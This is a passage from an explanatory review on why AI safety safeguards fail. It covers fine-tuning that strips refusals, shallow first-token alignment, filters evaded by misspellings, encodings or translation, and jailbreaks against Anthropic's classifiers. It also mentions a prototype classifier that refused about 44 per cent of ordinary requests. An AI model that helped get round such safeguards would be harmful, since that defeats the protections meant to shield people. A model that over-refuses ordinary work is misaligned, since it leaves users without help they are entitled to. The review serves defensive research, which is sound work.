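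Further training on harmless data also weakened safety, but by less. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers that many people use to make models more helpful. The table shows harmfulness rates in per cent. The starting rates vary because the researchers used a different system prompt with each collection.

| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2 7B, before | Llama-2 7B, after |
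|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful | 1.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| 100 harmful | 1.8 | 91.8 | 0.3 | 80.0 |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) summarises two other studies, both from 2023, that removed safeguards by training on 100 harmful examples and, for GPT-4, on 340. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers reported that training on a single prompt had weakened safety in fifteen models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and had raised one model's attack success rate on a broad test from 13 to 93 per cent.

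A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the examples its customers upload. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 check the 100 harmful examples, it flagged all of them, but such checks can't prevent the damage done by harmless data. The company can also mix its own examples of refusals into the customer's data. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent. With Alpaca, adding 500 cut it from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent. Both rates were still well above those before fine-tuning. The researchers told OpenAI their results before publication, so its service may since have changed. Someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the model without any of these measures.

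### Unstable scores

Fraser and colleagues wanted to compare ways of limiting this damage, but found they first had to check whether the measurements were reliable. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on Alpaca and Dolly, five times for each combination of model and data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled.

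In the most extreme case, one seed gave a score of 0.73 and another gave 0.82. Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model repeatedly, more so after fine-tuning than before. If two defences differ by nine points and each has had only one training run, the difference may therefore be chance. A rise from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent is far too large to be chance. Fraser and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made every combination of model and data they tested substantially more harmful.

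The scoring rule also matters. Fraser and colleagues found a nearly harmless answer that was labelled as "fulfilling" a request for hate speech, while other answers with the same label were highly toxic.

The same study suggests why harmless data can reduce safety. The researchers had one of the models answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Safety fell much less than it did with the datasets' original answers. Fine-tuning therefore does little damage by itself, and most of the loss comes from content or formats that are new to the model.

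### The first words of a reply

The best-known explanation for the fragility is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each choice depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole harmful reply is therefore a product:

P(harmful reply) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

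Suppose the first factor is 0.9 and the second is 0.8 before safety training, so their product is 0.72. Training could reduce both factors, or it could cut the first to 0.001 and leave the second at 0.8, which would reduce the product to 0.0008. In the second case, the model would look very safe in ordinary tests but would have almost no safeguard once a reply got past its first token.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that a few opening words can produce most of the behaviour that safety training is supposed to produce. They compared Llama-2 and Gemma with versions of the same models from before safety training. Over the course of a harmful answer, the two versions' predictions differed much more for the first few tokens than for later ones. The safety-trained Llama-2 began 96.1 per cent of its replies to harmful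 requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers began the replies of the Llama-2 version without safety training with a refusal, its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6 per cent to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the wording.

Qi, Panda and colleagues tracked Llama-2 as it was fine-tuned on harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 per cent at the start to 22.4 per cent after two steps, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six. Over those steps, the model's probabilities shifted most for the first few tokens of its responses.

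That pattern might have accompanied the loss of safety without causing it, so the researchers changed the fine-tuning procedure to penalise large shifts in the first five tokens of a response and constrain later tokens much less. After training on 100 harmful examples, attacks on Llama-2 succeeded 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent under the usual procedure. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9 and 81.6 per cent. Both models could still learn ordinary tasks. Llama-2 summarised conversations almost as well as usual, though it scored 37.4 instead of 41.7 per cent on school mathematics. These results are strong evidence that the opening tokens matter to safety, but only a company that runs the fine-tuning itself can use this method as a defence.

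Qi, Panda and colleagues deepened Llama-2's safety training by using replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. With the first five tokens of a harmful reply already supplied, the attack success rate fell from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the retrained model, although in several cases less completely, which suggests that shallow safety training is not the whole problem.

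A later paper, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), describes a staged training method that extends the effect of safety training further into the reply. Across three models, it suppresses unsafe replies about three times as strongly in total as the standard method, and the difference persists between the 20th and 100th tokens. The study links this to better resistance when an attacker supplies the opening of the reply, which is different from resistance to fine-tuning.

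A model's internal recognition of harm doesn't appear to be shallow in the same way. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful reply gets longer, the activations distinguish it more clearly from harmless text. The signal is strong at certain formatting markers that normally come just before the model's reply, which the researchers inserted partway through it, but much weaker at the reply's own words. So the model may have the information it needs to stop, without that information affecting what it writes next.

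### A small share of the weights

A second explanation is that safety behaviour depends on particular weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in two Llama-2 chat models contributed to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to ordinary tasks. They then picked out the weights that ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary tasks, about 3 per cent of the total.

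Setting refusal weights to zero, except those that also serve ordinary tasks, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90 per cent. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests, which had been 0.58 in the 7-billion-parameter model, stayed above 0.5. When the researchers removed the highest-ranking refusal weights without making this exception, accuracy fell to about 0.35, and the model lost much of its general ability along with its safety.

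If those weights were the whole safeguard, freezing them during fine-tuning should preserve the model's safety behaviour. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on harmless examples from Alpaca while freezing weights, starting with those most important for safety. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
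|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Fine-tuning on 100 examples removed nearly all refusals even with two thirds of the weights frozen. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes through the network that bypass the original safety mechanism. This would also explain why protecting a small group of weights can do little to preserve refusal, even when the finished model needs those weights to refuse.

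The 94 per cent is hard to compare with the 16.1 per cent that Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported for the same model and collection. Wei and colleagues counted every reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success, so their figure may include useless or harmless replies. The earlier study counted only answers that GPT-4 rated as most harmful. The two studies also used different test requests and training procedures.

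Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute the idea that safety can be isolated within a model's weights. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Training changes every weight by some amount, and one can treat the full list of changes as a direction in a very large space. They extracted the strongest directions from the changes made by safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each change that lay along those directions.

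The safety directions made both harmful training and mathematics training more effective than random directions did. If they were specific to safety, harmful training should have depended on them more than mathematics training did. The researchers also trained models on a mixture of four parts mathematics to one part harmful answers, and removed the part of the resulting change that lay along the safety directions. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced the gains in mathematics. Activations gave a similar result, since those for two sets of harmful requests were not always more similar to each other than to those for harmless requests.

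The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since both found that the weights and directions most important for safety are also important for everything else. They disagree about whether anything specific to safety remains once the shared part is set aside. Wei and colleagues looked for such a remainder and found it, while Ponkshe and colleagues mostly compared the strongest directions and could easily have missed a small one. This comparison could also miss the refusal direction, because most of the variation in a model's activations presumably reflects the subject of a request and not whether to refuse it. Harmful training also had only a modest effect on some of Ponkshe and colleagues' models. In the smallest Qwen model, average harmfulness rose from 1.55 to 2.09 on a scale from 1 to 5, so there was little added harm to locate.

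The result still matters for defence because several proposed methods try to keep fine-tuning safe by blocking changes along supposed safety directions. If the same directions carry most of the useful learning, blocking them will make fine-tuning less useful roughly as much as it makes it safer.

### Safety routing

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, propose an explanation that fits much of this evidence. They suggest that a model learns to represent harmful content during its first, general stage of training, that safety training mainly teaches it to route those representations to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this routing but leaves the representations largely intact.

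Fine-tuning Llama-3.1 8B on 100 harmless examples raised its attack success rate from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate rose from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. The rate for a version of Llama already trained on about 10,000 additional refusals still rose from 0 to 59.6 per cent.

Guo and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, gradient conflict, which holds that harmless data damages safety because a few unusual examples push the model's weights against what safety training did. They trained models on the examples that conflicted least. Choosing these examples by one measure of conflict lowered Llama's attack success rate from 76.2 to 52.7 per cent. Another measure lowered it only to 66.7 per cent, and for the version with the most safety training, the least conflicting examples did slightly more damage than random ones. Conflict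 seems to make the loss of safety worse in many cases, but safety collapses even without it.

The researchers worked out which words the activations at each layer of the models made more likely. After fine-tuning, refusal words still grew stronger through the middle and late layers, but compliance words rose earlier and ended up stronger. The researchers also measured how sensitive refusal was to small changes in the weights. In one part of the final layer, this sensitivity had increased 11.2 times, compared with 1.2 times for a test of science knowledge.

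Guo and colleagues then copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer's activations largely determine the next word in any language model. Copying them should therefore restore that preference wherever the damage began.

The speed of recovery is more persuasive. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0 per cent, and after training on 5,000, 50 were enough. Even without any change to the weights, starting the response with a refusal phrase lowered the rate from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the Llama version with the most safety training, and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in a version with less. Neither an opening phrase nor ten examples can teach a model much about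 what is dangerous, so most of that knowledge must have survived. Zhao and colleagues' finding that recognising harm is largely separate from refusing also supports this.

Training on the 100 examples also noticeably damaged other abilities, though Guo and colleagues describe this damage as comparatively mild. On a broad test of academic knowledge, Llama-3.1's score fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent and Qwen's from 74.3 to 69.7. All the experiments used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether much larger models behave the same way.

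### Is it a single-feature failure?

The number of examples needed to remove a safeguard measures how much effort an attacker needs. Training on only ten examples can change every weight in a model, so a small number doesn't show how many features the safeguard depends on.

The opening of the reply is the best candidate for a single feature that safety behaviour depends on. Qi, Panda and colleagues identified it partly by comparing models before and after safety training, which doesn't require a successful attack. Supplying a refusal opening makes a model without safety training much safer, and protecting the opening during fine-tuning preserves most refusals. But if the opening were all that mattered, a model with deeper safety training should have resisted harmful examples much better than it did.

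The 3 per cent of weights that Wei and colleagues identified are a poorer candidate for the single feature. Removing them disables refusal, as one would expect of a single-feature safeguard, but fine-tuning also disables it when those weights cannot change. Presumably, many different sets of changes can make the model comply.

Harmless fine-tuning is also not a targeted change, because nobody aims it at the safeguard. A company that trains a model on customer-service conversations may weaken refusal without knowing it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that current safety training leaves refusal easy to override through many different changes, which is somewhat different from the claim about single features. Some of these changes act mainly through the first words of the reply.

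### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

One response is to practise against the attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. During training, the program repeatedly takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it as an attacker would. It then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would work less well. The quantity it tries to minimise has two parts:

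a × (success of the simulated attacks) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

The constants a and b set the balance between the two parts. Without the second part, the program could succeed by ruining the model, since a model that writes only nonsense is very hard to misuse.

The researchers first used the method to keep Llama-3 8B from answering multiple-choice questions on specialist subjects related to weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy. They then ran up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows average accuracy on the questions after the attacks, where lower is safer, and how much general knowledge the model lost before any attack.

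| Subject | No defence | Best earlier defence | TAR | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

By this measure, TAR withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps, where earlier defences had mostly failed, but it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. It was also much less successful at protecting refusal. After tampering, attacks succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time with TAR and 72.5 per cent with ordinary refusal training. TAR's protection was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning that the simulated attacks had not covered.

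Independent tests of TAR were less encouraging. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined TAR and another recent defence, and concluded that evaluations can easily make such safeguards look more durable than they are. It recommends that developers limit their claims to precisely defined attacks. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che and colleagues, 2025) also tested TAR. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarises the two re-tests as showing that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, and that the models it produced wrote noticeably less fluent text and lost unrelated abilities. The problem therefore lay partly in the defence and partly in its inventors' evaluation, even though that evaluation included 26 attacks.

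*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that someone who runs an open-weight model can often get past its safeguards with less effort by changing its activations or the messages it receives than by fine-tuning it. Removing the refusal direction is one way to change the activations.

### Leaving out the dangerous material

O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by keeping dangerous material out of the model's training data. A model that refuses to explain something may still contain the explanation, so fine-tuning only has to bring it out. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it.

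The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. The filter first searched each document for specialist terms. In one version, a small classifier then examined the documents that contained several of these terms, so that ordinary biology would stay in. This two-stage filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document that contained several of the terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.

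The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects and, as far as the tests could show, no worse on anything else. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, which is far more for an attacker to gather than ten examples. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the defences they used for comparison could withstand. They note that attackers have consistently undone earlier methods within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

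The models in this experiment were small and had no chatbot training. The unfiltered version answered only about half of the biology questions correctly, so the result may not carry over to a model that could infer the missing facts from the rest of its training data. Filtering can keep out specialist knowledge that few documents contain, but a developer could hardly remove everything that helps a model write an insult or a fraudulent email without also removing much of ordinary language.

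The filtered models could still use dangerous information they had not learned in training if it appeared in the message, as it might if the model had a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second defence, which disrupts a model's activations when it processes harmful text, helped against this. But none of the defences they tested, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the information in the message.

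## Why do filters miss a request that has been reworded or encoded?

A user can reword a message without access to a model's weights or a fine-tuning service, so disguised requests are the main risk for a company that keeps its weights private. Filters are meant to catch these requests, but they can check only the text they receive.

### Keyword filters

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. Suppose a spam filter blocks every email that contains "casino". It only compares characters, so it passes an email that says "cas1no", even though the recipient can still read the word. It also blocks an email from a friend who wants to watch the film *Casino*.

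This safeguard clearly relies on a single feature. The programmer wrote that feature down, so nobody has to infer it from a failure. Changing one character removes the feature, and the advertisement still works.

Converting text back to normal spelling before checking it is a better repair than adding more spellings to the list. If a sender can write each letter of a six-letter word in three ways, the list would need 3⁶ = 729 spellings for that word, before counting added spaces or missing letters. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018) reports that converting the text first restored the intended scores of a more advanced filter.

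Correcting misspellings doesn't help a filter catch a substitute that is itself a real word. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) cites research on political activists in China who replaced censored keywords on the social network Weibo with words that sound the same. Readers could work out the meaning from the sound, but the text contained no forbidden word or misspelling for the filter to detect.

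### Classifiers that learn from examples

Developers can build a classifier without a list of words by collecting messages, having people label them, and training a program to predict the labels. The program scores each new message, and the operator blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. Such a classifier could learn that "casino" is suspicious near "free spins" and harmless near "film". But training reinforces any pattern that predicts the labels. If most of the insulting examples contain one of a few hundred rude words, a classifier can predict most labels correctly just by detecting those words.

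An early example is Perspective, a service that scores comments for rudeness, which Google and its sister organisation Jigsaw launched in 2017. Its developers trained it on millions of online comments, each rated by a panel of ten people. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, tested it on nine sample sentences from the Perspective website. One of them called the reader an idiot and had a toxicity score of 84 per cent. Doubling one letter in "idiot" lowered the score to 20 per cent. With the word spelled correctly, a version saying the reader was not an idiot still scored 73 per cent.

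Together, these two changes test whether a filter responds to form or to meaning. The extra letter alters only the form of the sentence, so the score should stay high. Adding "not" barely changes the form but reverses the meaning, so the score should drop sharply. Perspective got both wrong, and its results for the other eight sentences were similar. Across all nine, misspelled versions scored between 2 and 20 per cent, and negated versions between 65 and 84 per cent. However, the researchers had chosen misspellings that worked, and they found that Perspective coped somewhat better with random ones.

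Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, compared seven hate-speech detectors and found that much of a detector's resistance to altered text depended on how it divided the text up. Five worked with whole words and replaced any word outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" marker, so a misspelled insult looked the same as any other unfamiliar word. The other two worked with short runs of characters, many of which survive a misspelling. At least one kind of surface change completely defeated each word-based detector, but none completely defeated the character-based ones.

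Training detectors on altered text restored much of their performance if the alterations were predictable. One word-based detector's score for finding hate speech fell from 0.76 out of 1 to 0.09 when the researchers replaced letters with numbers by a fixed rule. After training on text altered by the same rule, it scored 0.77. Typing errors are less predictable because they can occur in many places. They lowered the score to 0.27, and training raised it only to 0.67.

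Google's researchers later built a model that reads text byte by byte and so has no fixed vocabulary. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) tested it on comments with up to half of the characters replaced by look-alikes. Its performance fell as they altered more characters, but it still outperformed every other model in the comparison. Further training on comments with 30 per cent of the characters altered fully restored its performance.

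Perspective, which will close on 31 December 2026, now catches the misspellings that evaded it in 2017. Gröndahl and colleagues found in 2018 that sentences with those misspellings already scored much higher than before, although another surface change still lowered the scores of all nine sentences. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) also reports high scores for the old misspellings. In these studies, training on a known disguise usually worked well, but it protected less against disguises the developers had not anticipated.

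### The mismatch between filter and model

A filter for a large language model has to recognise dangerous requests in many more forms than a spam filter does. Spam has to be readable to the person who receives it, which limits how it can be disguised. A large language model can process dozens of languages and many computer encodings because its training data included them.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes this problem for refusal training. Safety training uses far less varied text than the first stage of training, so a model can learn to follow instructions in forms that the safety examples never included. The paper calls this mismatched generalisation. In its main example, Claude v1.3, then one of the leading models, refused a harmful request in plain English but answered it when it was written in a standard computer encoding. The researchers could not inspect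 the companies' training data, so they presented the missing safety examples as the likely cause.

The same reasoning applies to a separate filter. There are four possible cases:

| | Model understands the message | Model doesn't understand it |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter recognises the danger** | Blocked | Blocked |
| **Filter doesn't recognise it** | Harmful answer possible | No useful answer |

A filter needs to recognise only the disguises that the model can read, but the number of these grows as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that its smaller model Haiku 4.5 could not. Replacing the smaller model with the larger one could therefore create a gap in an unchanged filter.

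For this reason, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued that making models larger would not solve the problem and might make it worse. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Running such a sophisticated filter on every message is expensive, and developers usually choose a smaller model instead.

### Paraphrase and translation in current filters

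Filters that are language models should recognise meaning better than the early version of Perspective did, but recent tests show that many still depend partly on the form of the text.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open-weight models that check a chatbot's answers. One model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41 and labelled it unsafe, perhaps because it contains the word "unsafe".

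The researchers then had a language model paraphrase a large set of answers, and counted how often at least one paraphrase of an answer received the opposite label from the original. This happened to less than 1 per cent of the answers that a filter had confidently labelled safe, but to between 36 and 75 per cent of those it had confidently labelled unsafe, depending on the filter. A change from unsafe to safe is the dangerous kind of error, because it lets a reworded unsafe answer through.

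These percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat. One changed label among several paraphrases was enough to count, and a model with only 4 billion parameters both wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the original meaning. Some label changes may have been correct because the paraphrase was milder than the original.

Training the filters to give all paraphrases of an answer similar scores reduced the variation by about 58 per cent and slightly improved their average accuracy. The benefit carried over only partly to styles absent from the training data, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. With these styles, the share of confidently unsafe answers that changed label fell from 58 to 37 per cent for Llama Guard 3, but the share of confidently safe answers that changed label rose from 6 to 10 per cent.

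Filters also do much worse on new requests than on published ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares filters' results on 1,300 public prompts and 145 that the researchers wrote. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best filter on the public prompts, judged 91.0 per cent of them correctly but only 33.8 per cent of the new ones. The study attributes the difference to wording, because the public prompts are openly harmful and the new ones present the request in a professional context. But the two sets contain different requests, so the new ones may be harder to judge. The filter may also have seen some of the public prompts in training.

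Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They tested 19 filters that check the actions of AI agents, which are models that use tools for tasks such as sending emails or making payments. Before each action, the filter receives the user's instruction, what the agent has done so far and what it is about to do. The researchers translated the instruction into five languages and left everything else unchanged. They also tested a version in which only the spacing differed, to measure how often a trivial change altered a filter's decision.

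Among the nine filters with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translating the instruction into French changed 1.5 per cent more decisions than changing the spacing did. The figure was 3.1 per cent for Turkish and 4.4 per cent for Amharic, so the effect was larger for languages that are rarer in training data. One small filter's detection rate for attacks fell by 7.4 percentage points when the instruction was in Amharic. Medium-sized filters tended instead to block more harmless actions. Four filters built for agents changed their decisions most often. Rewording the instruction in English had less effect than translating it.

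The error rates of the filters based on leading commercial models changed by about one percentage point at most, but these filters may not understand all five languages equally well. The strongest, based on Gemini 3.8 Flash, made exactly the same decisions when the researchers removed the instruction. It was judging the action without using the instruction, so the instruction's language could not affect its decisions. The experiment also didn't disguise the harmful action, so the small effects don't show how well these filters would detect a harmful request in Amharic.

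There is strong evidence that filters that respond to the form of a request are fragile. Keyword lists and word-based detectors failed after tiny changes that would confuse no human reader. It is harder to say how fragile a filter that responds only to meaning would be, because the current filters in these studies respond to both form and meaning. The results suggest that filters become more robust as they rely less on particular wordings, whether because they are larger or are trained on more varied data.

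### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented attempt to build a filter that recognises the same meaning in many forms is Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The system starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what it should allow and block. For chemical weapons, for example, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals.

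The researchers had a language model write many requests and answers of each kind. They then translated and paraphrased these examples and applied known jailbreak techniques, so the training data would contain the same content in many forms. They trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier checks the user's message before the model answers. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

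In the main automated test in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system faced attempts to obtain information about chemical weapons, some using techniques absent from its training. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. This is strong evidence that a filter can recognise disguises it was not trained on, though all the attempts aimed at the same ten questions.

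Sharma and colleagues also found that classifiers caught more attacks when they were larger or trained on more data. Applying more kinds of transformation to the training examples generally helped too. These results fit the idea that a filter fails when it has been trained on a narrower range of data than the model it protects.

The classifiers increased the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent and refused an additional 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations. An earlier, much stricter prototype had refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. Anthropic offered rewards of up to $15,000 for getting past this prototype, and about 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful participants often reworded a question until it sounded harmless,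 or got very long answers that happened to include some of the expected facts. The researchers thought many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

Few people would want to use a chatbot that refuses 44 per cent of ordinary requests, so the later version, with fewer refusals, is more relevant. But the participants had not attacked that version. Anthropic has since reported that a bug bounty programme for the first-generation classifiers produced one universal jailbreak.

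Further testing showed a more basic weakness, which was that each classifier saw only one side of the conversation (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). The input classifier could miss harmful content that became apparent only once the model had worked on the input, and the output classifier could miss a harmful answer whose real meaning depended on the request. In 695,000 test queries against a system of this kind, testers found 13 attacks that obtained answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight, and those four took an average of 27 hours to find.

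This failure differs from the keyword filter's because even a filter that understood language perfectly could miss the danger in an answer whose meaning depends on a request it hasn't seen. Training a classifier on more spellings or languages doesn't solve this. Anthropic's successor system instead includes a classifier that reads the request and the answer together.

### The price of disguise

Getting past a filter doesn't help an attacker much if the model then gives a bad answer. A model may make more mistakes when it also has to decode the request and disguise its reply. Such mistakes would give some protection even when the filter fails, especially against people who lack the expertise to notice them.

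Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two disguises that exploited the weakness in the first classifiers reduced a model's accuracy. They tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. The model answered 74.2 per cent of the plain questions correctly, but only 32.3 per cent under one disguise and 49 per cent under the other. Guessing would give about 25 per cent, so the first disguise removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half.

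Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax, a term from Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*. It is the share of a model's normal accuracy that disappears under a jailbreak:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

The results imply that Claude Opus 4 loses about 56 per cent of its ability under the first disguise and 34 per cent under the second. Nikolić and colleagues count only the questions the model agrees to answer, so that refusals aren't mistaken for a loss of ability.

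Answers to truly dangerous questions are hard to grade because few people know the right answers and an unrestricted model is rarely available for comparison. The researchers avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions, such as school mathematics, and then using jailbreaks to get answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safety training and rewrote the mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs. Strange subject matter might itself make a problem harder, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions as controls.

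Of the eight kinds of jailbreak tested, one reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92 per cent, while others had almost no effect. Jailbreaks that got past refusal equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent, even though some of the jailbreaks obtained an answer more than 99 per cent of the time.

Nikolić and colleagues also found that jailbreaks reduced performance about as much in a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as in one with 8 billion. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that the loss differed between newer Claude models. Across 28 jailbreaks tested on five sets of biology and other science questions, the average loss was 33.1 per cent for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 per cent for Opus 4.6 when it could reason at length before answering.

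The two studies used different models and mostly different jailbreaks, so they don't directly contradict each other. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might, which would make the tax look smaller. But they used the same method for every model, so their comparison is good evidence that more capable Claude models lose less. This is partly because those models are better at decoding. In the transcripts the researchers examined, models that decoded a question were much more likely to answer it correctly.

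Disguising a request still impairs difficult reasoning more than recall. The average loss across all models was 21.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 12.0 per cent on a set of biology questions that required little reasoning. In a preliminary test in which Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, the average loss was 40 per cent. Disguising requests may therefore still hinder long, complicated projects more than single questions.

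Disguises vary in how much they reduce the model's accuracy, and an attacker can choose among them. Suppose one disguise gets past a filter 90 per cent of the time but leaves the model with 40 per cent of its accuracy, and another gets past 60 per cent of the time and leaves 95 per cent. The second is more useful to the attacker, since 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The average loss of accuracy over all known disguises is a poor guide to the risk if a single good one is available.

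Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's current classifiers, using 25 harmful biology requests, and measured how often each jailbreak got through and how much accuracy the model lost. Most rarely got through. Some complicated encodings got through between 52 and 92 per cent of the time, but the model lost about a third of its accuracy. One automated attack got through at least 92 per cent of the time, and the model lost less than 5 per cent of its accuracy. The researchers therefore recommend that when developers make a safety case, an argument that a model is safe enough to release, they should not assume that jailbreaks will make the model much less capable.

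## Do safeguards that check several features hold out longer?

The obvious way to strengthen a safeguard that depends on one feature is to add more features. Plant breeders have combined resistance genes for decades, a practice called pyramiding, and AI developers similarly put several filters around a model. In both fields, an extra feature helps much less when the change that defeats one feature also defeats the next.

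### Two genes in one crop

Suppose one spore in 10,000 has a mutation that lets it escape one resistance gene, and one in 10,000 has a different mutation that lets it escape another. If the mutations are independent, the chance that a spore has both is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million. Among a billion spores, about 100,000 could infect a variety with just one of the genes, but only about ten could infect a variety with both. *Crop immunity against viruses*, a review of resistance to plant viruses, calls this multiplication of probabilities the "dogma" behind pyramids.

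If one mutation defeats both genes, the chance of a double escape returns to 1 in 10,000 and the extra gene adds nothing. Many real cases lie between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a formula for AI filters that applies equally well to genes. If two protections fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

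Here ρ is the correlation between the failures. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. In the example above, a correlation of 0.01, which is too weak for most experiments to detect, raises the chance of a double escape about a hundredfold, from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in a million.

Two genes for resistance to the stem canker fungus can amount to one feature. Petit-Houdenot and Fudal report that *Rlm1* and *LepR3* lie on different chromosomes but both detect the product of *AvrLm1*. The deletion that ended *Rlm1* resistance in France would therefore defeat a variety with both genes, even though such a variety would look like a pyramid. French farmers have also grown varieties that combine *Rlm3* with *Rlm7*. These genes match different fungal genes, but *20-years of Leptosphaeria maculans population survey in France* reports that the combination favoured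 strains able to overcome both, and calls it a risky strategy.

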